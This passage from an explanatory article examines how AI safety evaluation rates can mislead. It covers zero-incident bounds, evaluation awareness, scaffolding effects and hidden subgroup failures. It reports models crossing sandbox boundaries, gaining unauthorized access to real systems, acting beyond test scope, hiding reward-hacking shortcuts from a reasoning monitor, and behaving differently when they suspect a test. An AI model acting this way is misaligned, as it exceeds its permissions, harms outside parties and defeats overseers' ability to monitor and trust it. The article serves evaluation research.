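| Automated audit | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 | Sessions in invented scenarios |
| Monitored use inside Anthropic | Workarounds, some with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of cases | Completions (single outputs from the model) |

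The audit ranking comes from *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model went through 2,300 audit sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Because each scenario gets about two sessions, a simple average gives a situation that arises once a year as much weight as one that arises every minute.

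The 0.01% is a rate per completion, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per task. If workarounds occurred at random in 0.01% of completions, about 2% of tasks that took 200 completions would contain at least one. If the workarounds clustered in a few difficult tasks, the share would be much lower.

The card also mentions that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. As with a red-teamer's single example, readers can't calculate a rate from this incident without knowing the number of attempts.

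Ordinary use can bring out worse behavior than scenarios designed to tempt a model, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviors emerged only later, in monitored use, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. The long, networked tasks that worried Anthropic were hard to reproduce in a test.

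### What zero incidents can rule out

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. How much a count of zero rules out depends on the number of cases behind it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

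(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no incidents | Upper 95% limit | Incidents at that limit in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A true rate of zero would fit the same data, so the limit is not an estimate of the true rate. But finding no misaligned behaviour in 1,000 test cases is weak reassurance about a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day.

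The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations of interest. If a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each, the 1,000 clean runs provide a lot of information about those ten scenarios. For the wider population of scenarios, n is closer to 10, and the exact limit is 26%.

Monitors also miss some incidents. If a monitor catches a share s of them, the limit rises to about 3/(s × n), so catching only half doubles the limit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked the monitor it uses to detect cheating against examples that people had found by hand, but it still treats its counts as lower bounds.

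Refusals also shrink the denominator. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused tasks, and sabotage can't be observed in a refused task. If a hypothetical model refuses 400 of 1,000 tasks and sabotages none of the others, the upper limit on its sabotage rate for the tasks it accepts is 3/600, or 0.5%, instead of 0.3%.

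Even a very large search can have the wrong denominator for some questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

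Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but the search deliberately included many kinds of transcript unrelated to security tests. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, so the rate among that partner's tests was presumably higher still. The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other incidents of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what Claude does when it has the opportunity.

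### From a weakened sandbox to deployment

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

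All three rates were measured only in scenarios where the boundary was weak. As with prompt injections, the rate in deployment also depends on how often real tasks have such a weak boundary. If one task in 10,000 did, Mythos 5.2 would cross the boundary in about 3 tasks per million and Mythos 5 in 39. If ten times as many did, both numbers would be ten times as high. The test therefore can't predict how often the models would cross a boundary in deployment. It gives better evidence for the ratio between the two models, about 13 to 1, although that could also change if real weak boundaries differ from the ones Anthropic built. Distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take tens of thousands of scenarios per model, so a smaller test can't show that the gap between those rates is real.

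Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the security safeguards that Fable 5 has. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

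That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. This rate is a serious concern for anyone who plans to give an agent a hard security task and an open internet connection. It is a poor predictor of how Fable 5 will behave when a customer asks it to tidy a spreadsheet, because the task, tools and safeguards all differ.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a scenario that closely resembles a real task may mislead evaluators if the model recognizes it as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase for a model's ability to detect testing and warns that some models may use this ability to appear safer than they are. This is a sampling problem because, if the model suspects a test in most lab cases but few real ones, the observed rate of misaligned behaviour mostly reflects how it acts when it suspects a test.

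UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. Excluding those cases leaves 40 of every 1,000. If there were no misbehaviour in those 40, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misbehaviour rate would be about 7%, compared with 0.3% if there were none in all 1,000.

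These 4% of scenarios are also unlikely to be typical. They may be the ones that gave the model the least temptation to misbehave, or ones where it suspected a test without writing that down. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of testing is "not always verbalized".

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is compatible with UK AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test with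 a measure that requires much less.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behavior, in either direction or size. The sandbox result shows why this matters. Suppose suspicion shaped 43% of those scenarios and always produced good behavior. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 5.4% in the other scenarios. If suspicion were present in 96% of them and always had that effect, the rate in the rest would be 78%, twice Mythos 5's overall rate. Nothing published suggests that suspicion has so complete an effect, but the frequency of suspicion alone can't rule it out.

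A model that suspects its surroundings aren't real may also do things it would otherwise avoid. Tests would then overstate misbehavior in ordinary use, although the suspicion is dangerous whenever it is wrong. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

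Evaluators can try to change the model's beliefs instead of discarding cases where it suspects a test. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 by inhibiting its internal representations of evaluation awareness. Running the same scenarios with and without the intervention keeps every case in the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual 4%. But changing a model's internal activity may alter more than its suspicion.

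### Google's 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts

A developer can also change the population that its monitors see. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning it.

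The number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% is a percentage of the earlier number of openly discussed shortcuts, but the other two figures appear to be percentages of all shortcuts. If so, and if the number of tasks stayed the same, 1,000 original shortcuts would have changed as follows.

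| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 198 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 544 |
| Share not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The total fell by 46%, but silent shortcuts rose by 77%. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would detect the 61% improvement and miss this increase.

The result would be worse if 11.2% and 36.4% were shares of all tasks, because silent shortcuts would then have risen by 25 percentage points. The total would have risen too, unless the model had openly discussed shortcuts in more than 41% of tasks before the change.

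Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### The software around the model

Benchmarks usually send a question straight to a model and record its reply. In ordinary use, software called scaffolding often sits between the model and the user. It may split a task into parts, pass them to several copies of the model and combine the results. A 2026 study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, measured how much scaffolding changes safety scores. It tested six models on four benchmarks, with direct access and with three kinds of scaffolding, and collected 62,808 observations in total.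 The author preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis in advance.

All three scaffolds slightly improved the average score on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The results for one scaffold, map-reduce, show details that the average hides. The percentages are the shares of answers that were not sycophantic.

| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce | Change in points |
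|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average of all six | 29.2% | 31% to 32% | +2.1 to +2.5 |

The same software made one model much more sycophantic and another much less so. A company using Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would learn almost nothing useful from the average.

Map-reduce also lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. The author traced most of that drop to the way the software split up multiple-choice questions, which almost never gave the answer options to the copies of the model doing the work. Keeping the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. The author then gave models the same questions in both formats.

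| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU exam questions (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 points to less than 2.5. Someone choosing a model for open-ended conversation might therefore rely on a difference that exists mostly in multiple-choice tests.

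The author argues that open-ended grading was not simply more lenient, since neither control score rose. Multiple choice rewards guessing, which weakens this argument a little. With four options, a model that scores 77% may know only about 69% of the answers and guess the rest. Lenient grading could have offset most of the drop expected on the facts test once guessing no longer helped, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 16 and 20 points.

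The choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.4%. The second figure presumably understates scaffolding's importance, because opposite effects on different models cancel out. Model rankings also reversed between benchmarks. The author concludes from this that no combined safety score is reliable, but four benchmarks are too few to establish that. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95% interval that extends to 0.752 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

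Preregistration makes the study more credible, particularly since the author reported that three of the five directional predictions failed. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and also got the highest safety scores, which is an obvious conflict, but the main conclusions held when that model was excluded. None of the four benchmarks measures sabotage or deception, so the effects on those behaviors may differ in size.

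### The case for artificial scenarios, and METR's doubts

Studying misbehavior by waiting for it in ordinary use would be slow. Suppose a dangerous opportunity arises in one task in a million and a model takes it 3% of the time. Researchers would need to watch about 33 million ordinary tasks to expect a single case. If they built 1,000 scenarios with that opportunity, they could expect about 30 cases and compare two versions of the model under the same conditions. OpenAI's use of selected hard conversations has a similar justification.

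UK AISI adds that alignment is harder to test than capability, because an alignment test must show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, whereas a capability test only has to show what the model can do. The institute's scenarios cast the model as a research assistant in an AI lab, a job that models already do. Such tests can find a failure early enough for developers to fix it, which is valuable even if nobody can use the result to estimate how often the failure would occur in deployment.

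Developers also use the tests to argue that their models are safe, which requires more evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines alignment tests with evidence about training, monitoring and the models' limited ability to act covertly. It lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

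In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the report's case on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But METR based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

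After the release of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk was still low. METR's reasoning makes that judgment harder to extend to future models. If the risk is low because a model can't yet do enough damage, a more capable successor could be dangerous even with the same 3.1% rate in the sandbox test.

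## When averages hide a failing group, and how reports can show it

Most of the misleading rates in the cases so far were calculated correctly but misled readers by leaving something out, usually one of five things.

| What went unseen | Cases | Effect on the headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| A small group with a high rate | Biologists using Fable 5, Yoruba speakers in a pooled safety score, highly vulnerable users asking for advice | The group is too small to move the average much |
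| Repeated exposure | Jailbreaks with hundreds of attempts, prompt injections with ten or more | A low rate per attempt becomes a high rate per target |
| A conditional denominator, which counts only some cases | Hallucination rates, harm rates that exclude refusals, the COMPAS error rates | Leaving cases out can reverse a ranking |
| A selected sample | OpenAI's hard conversations, rated Claude conversations, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave | The rate applies only to the selected cases |
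| An unrepresentative judge | Preference models trained mostly on one group's choices, automated judges that mistake refusals for harm | The rate partly measures the judge's preferences or mistakes |

A careful reader can often spot the last four by checking how the evaluators counted attempts, chose cases and graded responses. A small failing group is harder to find, because the average alone doesn't show whether there is one.

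### How small a hidden group has to be

If a group makes up a share w of all cases and fails at rate r, and everyone else fails at rate r₀, then:

overall rate = r₀ + w(r − r₀)

If a group makes up a share w of cases, and a system fails at rate r for that group and r₀ for everyone else, the group raises the overall failure rate above r₀ by only w(r − r₀). Suppose the group makes up 1% of cases, and the system fails 50% of the time for the group and 0.5% of the time for everyone else. The overall rate is about 1%, the same as for a system that fails 1% of the time for everybody.

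A failing group stays hidden if it raises the overall failure rate too little for readers to notice. If a group makes up 1% of the population, its failure rate could go from almost nothing to 50% and add only half a percentage point to the overall rate, which readers could mistake for an ordinary difference between versions.

The overall failure rate limits how high a group's failure rate can be, because the group can't have more failures than the total. The limit is the overall rate divided by the group's share of the cases. If the overall rate is 1%, a group with 10% of the cases can fail at most 10% of the time, but a group with 1% of the cases or fewer could fail every time.

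### Finding the group in a sample

A random sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 members of the 1% group, give or take 20. If 50 of those 100 fail, the 95% interval around their failure rate runs from 40% to 60%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, so the problem would stay hidden only if nobody calculated the group's rate separately. For smaller groups, the sample may contain too few members to give a useful estimate.

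| Group's share | Overall failure rate | Expected members in a sample of 10,000 | 95% interval if half of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.45% | 1,000 | 47% to 53% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.505% | 1 | Too few to estimate |

In the last row, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from the group.

Evaluators can measure a small group's failure rate more precisely by oversampling, which means collecting more cases from the group than its share would supply. Suppose they take 400 cases from the 1% group and 9,600 from everyone else. The interval around the group's rate narrows to between 45% and 55%. Oversampling also inflates the raw overall rate to 2.5%, so they have to weight each group's rate by its true share to get back to 1%. The weighted figure is slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample (within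 0.15 points instead of 0.19), because the extra cases come from the group whose results vary most. But evaluators need to know who belongs to the group before they sample, and how large the group is.

### What a report should include

| Practice | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Name the unit, the population and any exclusions | Applying a rate to the wrong people or cases |
| Give at least two denominators | Conclusions that depend on a single choice of denominator |
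| Give subgroup and worst-group results with intervals | Missing a failing group, or mistaking chance for failure |
| Reweight results to the expected use | A test mix that differs from the reader's own |
| Oversample small groups | Intervals too wide to be useful |
| Check the judge's accuracy in each subgroup | Grading errors that create or hide a gap |
| Publish item-level data | Being limited to the groups that the authors chose |

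Most of these practices add only a few words. Take an invented sentence of a familiar kind: "The chatbot gives unsafe replies to only 1% of requests." If the small group in the example above were people writing in Yoruba, a better version would be:

> In a random sample of 10,000 text requests from one week of use, two reviewers rated 1.0% of replies unsafe (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). The rate was 50% for the 100 requests in Yoruba (40% to 60%) and 0.5% for the rest (0.4% to 0.7%). The Yoruba requests came from 90 users, and 47 of them received at least one unsafe reply. The sample excludes requests with images.

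A headline has no room for all that, but it could still say "1% overall, and half of replies in Yoruba".

Subgroup findings can depend on the unit of analysis. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the errors of five companies' speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips. When they treated each clip as a case, they found strong evidence that race and gender together affected errors in a way that their separate effects could not explain. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and the evidence disappeared when they treated each speaker as a case.

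*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state whether a result describes a single trial or a setting where people rephrase the same request hundreds of times. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not be a real improvement. The post treats overlapping intervals as a sign that two scores may not differ, which is too strict as a general rule. With 1,000 questions each, the intervals for 83% and 87% still overlap slightly, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

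Reweighting lets readers replace the test's mix of cases with their own. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare responses from two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software, far more than a school or hospital would expect from its own users. The researchers built a tool that lets users choose and weight topics and see how the ranking changes.

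However, reweighting can't make up for missing data. Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into 400 narrow topics, so the 135,634 votes on 53 models average about 13 per model on each topic. If half of a reader's use falls in a topic that supplies 1% of a 10,000-prompt test, the reweighted score is only about as precise as one from 400 prompts. Evaluators also often don't consider expected use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two existing statistical frameworks for AI evaluation assume the test data represent expected use, without modeling that use.

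Checking the judge on a representative sample of cases can miss its errors on a small group. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends such a check for automated scoring. But a representative sample of 500 would include only about five members of a 1% group, so the judge could be wrong about most of that group and still pass. A judge could also pass while missing most cases that call for a rare verdict. Reynolds tested three judge models, each with two amounts of information. None identified more than two of the 11 responses that he had labeled partial successes, and the judge that did best overall never used that label.

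*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores, which it describes as the status quo. A simple correction is to have people grade some of the same responses and add the average difference (human score minus judge score) to the judge's rate. Evaluators need to do this separately for each group. Suppose a judge rates 10% of responses harmful in both English and Yoruba, and human graders agree about English but find 25% harmful in the Yoruba responses they check. A single correction based mostly on English responses would leave the Yoruba rate near 10%.

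Item-level data, meaning the result for every test item, let readers calculate rates for groups that the authors did not consider. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has 32,400 graded responses from 81 models to 400 harmful requests. According to the page, this version sends each request directly, whereas the original benchmark used 16 attack methods and a different judge. Scores from the two versions therefore come from different tests, even though they share a name.

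Evaluators have good reasons to keep some test items secret. ISED lists dangerous technical content, working attacks, and questions that developers could use to train a model for the test. But evaluators can often publish each item's language, subject and verdict without its text, which is enough to calculate subgroup rates.

### Small samples and many comparisons

Dividing data into subgroups quickly leaves too few cases in each. In another test, Herlihy and colleagues used data on 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 620 were women over 80, and only six of those women were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide a failing group again.

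Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a system performs equally well for 20 groups and an evaluator tests each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. For the same reason, the worst group's measured failure rate tends to be higher than its true rate. If all 20 groups have a true failure rate of 5% and the test includes 100 cases from each, the worst group will typically show a rate of about 9%. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes similar problems in clinical trials, where researchers often examine 10 to 30 subgroups and tend to read too much into the most extreme results. Choosing the groups in advance and retesting surprising results on new data help reduce these errors.

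Partial pooling is a statistical remedy. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group has less data:

pooled estimate = overall rate + k × (group's own rate − overall rate)

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ is how much the groups' true rates typically vary. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10%, τ is 5 percentage points and σ² is 0.09. Three groups of different sizes each fail half of their test cases.

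| Cases in the group | Own rate | k | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.14 | 16% |
| 60 | 50% | 0.63 | 35% |
| 600 | 50% | 0.94 | 48% |

Six cases are weak evidence about a group's true rate, so the estimate moves most of the way back to 10%, but with six hundred cases it hardly moves.

Herlihy and colleagues found that three methods of this general kind were much more accurate than the usual approach of calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), following the statisticians Gelman, Hill and Yajima, notes that separate estimates can exaggerate differences between small groups. When Reynolds applied partial pooling to his comparison of judges, the one effect that had stood out shrank most of the way to the average, and its interval now included zero.

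AI evaluators already use related methods. NIST tested this family of statistical models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pooled results across five tasks to estimate how much an AI model helped beginners compared with the internet alone.

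Pooling can hide an unusual group, just as an average can. If the group of six does fail half the time, the pooled estimate of 16% is far too low. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found this problem in estimates of students' test results. Heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups that differed from the rest, particularly Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, who averaged about two per state in the sample. A report should therefore give the raw count beside the pooled estimate. Evaluators should also choose the method before they see the results, since a developer with an embarrassing result for a small group would have a reason to prefer pooling.

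Failing to find a difference does not prove that groups fare equally. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in false negative rates among their diabetes patients, but the intervals were so wide that they judged the sample too small to settle the question.

### Gaps that come from who is in the group

Even a precisely measured gap in error rates between two groups may not mean that a system treats them differently. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 2% of clear cases and 20% of ambiguous ones in both groups. The group with a larger share of ambiguous cases will have a higher overall error rate.

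| | Share of clear cases | Share of ambiguous cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 11% |

Group B's error rate is nearly three times as high only because more of its cases are ambiguous.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in their circumstances, even the best possible predictor will usually perform better for some groups than for others. For example, social conditions affect health, so a medical model can be as accurate as the data allow and still have unequal error rates. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness.

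They recommend adding a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of cases. In the example, the whole population would have an 11% error rate if it had group B's mix. Group B's error rate is also 11%, so the mix explains the entire gap. They also tried the method on US census data. People's other recorded characteristics explained more of the racial and ethnic differences in model performance when the models predicted income than when they predicted enrollment in public health insurance.

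A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose the classifier makes errors on 20% of ambiguous cases only because its developer collected too few of them for training, and better data would reduce that to 5%. The adjusted gap would be zero both before and after the change, although group B's error rate would fall from 11% to 3.5%. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate poor training from real differences between groups. Deciding what to adjust for also depends on what one thinks causes the differences. Reports should give the raw rate too, because people in group B experience an 11% error rate whatever the explanation.

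Neither approach is reliable if the sample is biased. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 2% of conversations with group A and 4% with group B, but group A's users report half of the bad advice and group B's users report a quarter. The reported rate would be 1% for both groups. Adjusting for conversation topic would not reveal the gap unless the evaluators knew that the groups differed in how often they report bad advice.

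### Missing group data and privacy

Chatbot companies often don't know a user's race, disability or health, so they can't calculate failure rates for these groups. Guessing these traits from a user's writing brings back the rare-event problem. Software with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong about more than half of the people it placed in a group that makes up 1% of users, so a 50% failure rate in that group would look like 24%. Language, subject and product are easier to record, and they were enough to reveal several of the failures in earlier cases.

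Collecting sensitive data carries its own risks. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that an evaluation's design can help or harm the people whose data it uses. Publishing results for very small groups could also identify someone. If a hospital reports that all six Hispanic women over 80 in its data returned within a month, anyone who knows that one of them was in the data learns something about her health.

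European law now gives evaluators more freedom to collect such data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows organizations that develop or deploy AI systems to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider must first establish that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Anyone who later wants to check whether the correction still works may have to collect the data again. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for strict limits of this sort.

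### From model cards to legal duties

Disaggregated reporting became a recognized practice in AI largely through model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses and gives its results for relevant groups and combinations of those groups. AI companies now publish much longer system cards, but they pool many of the results. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card gives one harmful-request score for seven languages combined.

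Government guidance has become more detailed, though it remains voluntary. In early 2026 NIST sought comments on its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July NAAIMES built on that draft with guidance that evaluators should state what a test covers and excludes, and measure distinct components separately. But this guidance deals mainly with capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, agent tests, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover most evaluations that produce alignment rates.

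US federal health rules require some disclosures about AI tools, including a form of model card. Santoro reported in April that the health department had proposed removing the model-card requirement. He argues that removing it would make rates for separate groups of patients more important, because outsiders would have even less information to audit.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain tools used in hiring or policing, to include in their instructions, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used (current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page). Providers owe this information to the organizations that deploy the system, not to the public. The article does not specify which groups to include, which denominator to use or how precise the results must be.

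This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates after the July amendments:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the act's other rules |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

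Incident reporting has a different schedule. The act's requirement that providers report serious incidents involving high-risk systems took effect on the general date in August 2026. It may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules for high-risk systems themselves do not apply until then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Either duty can give regulators a count of incidents, but they would also need usage figures to calculate a rate.

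Technical standards could settle some questions that Article 13 leaves open, such as how to measure performance for a small group. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.
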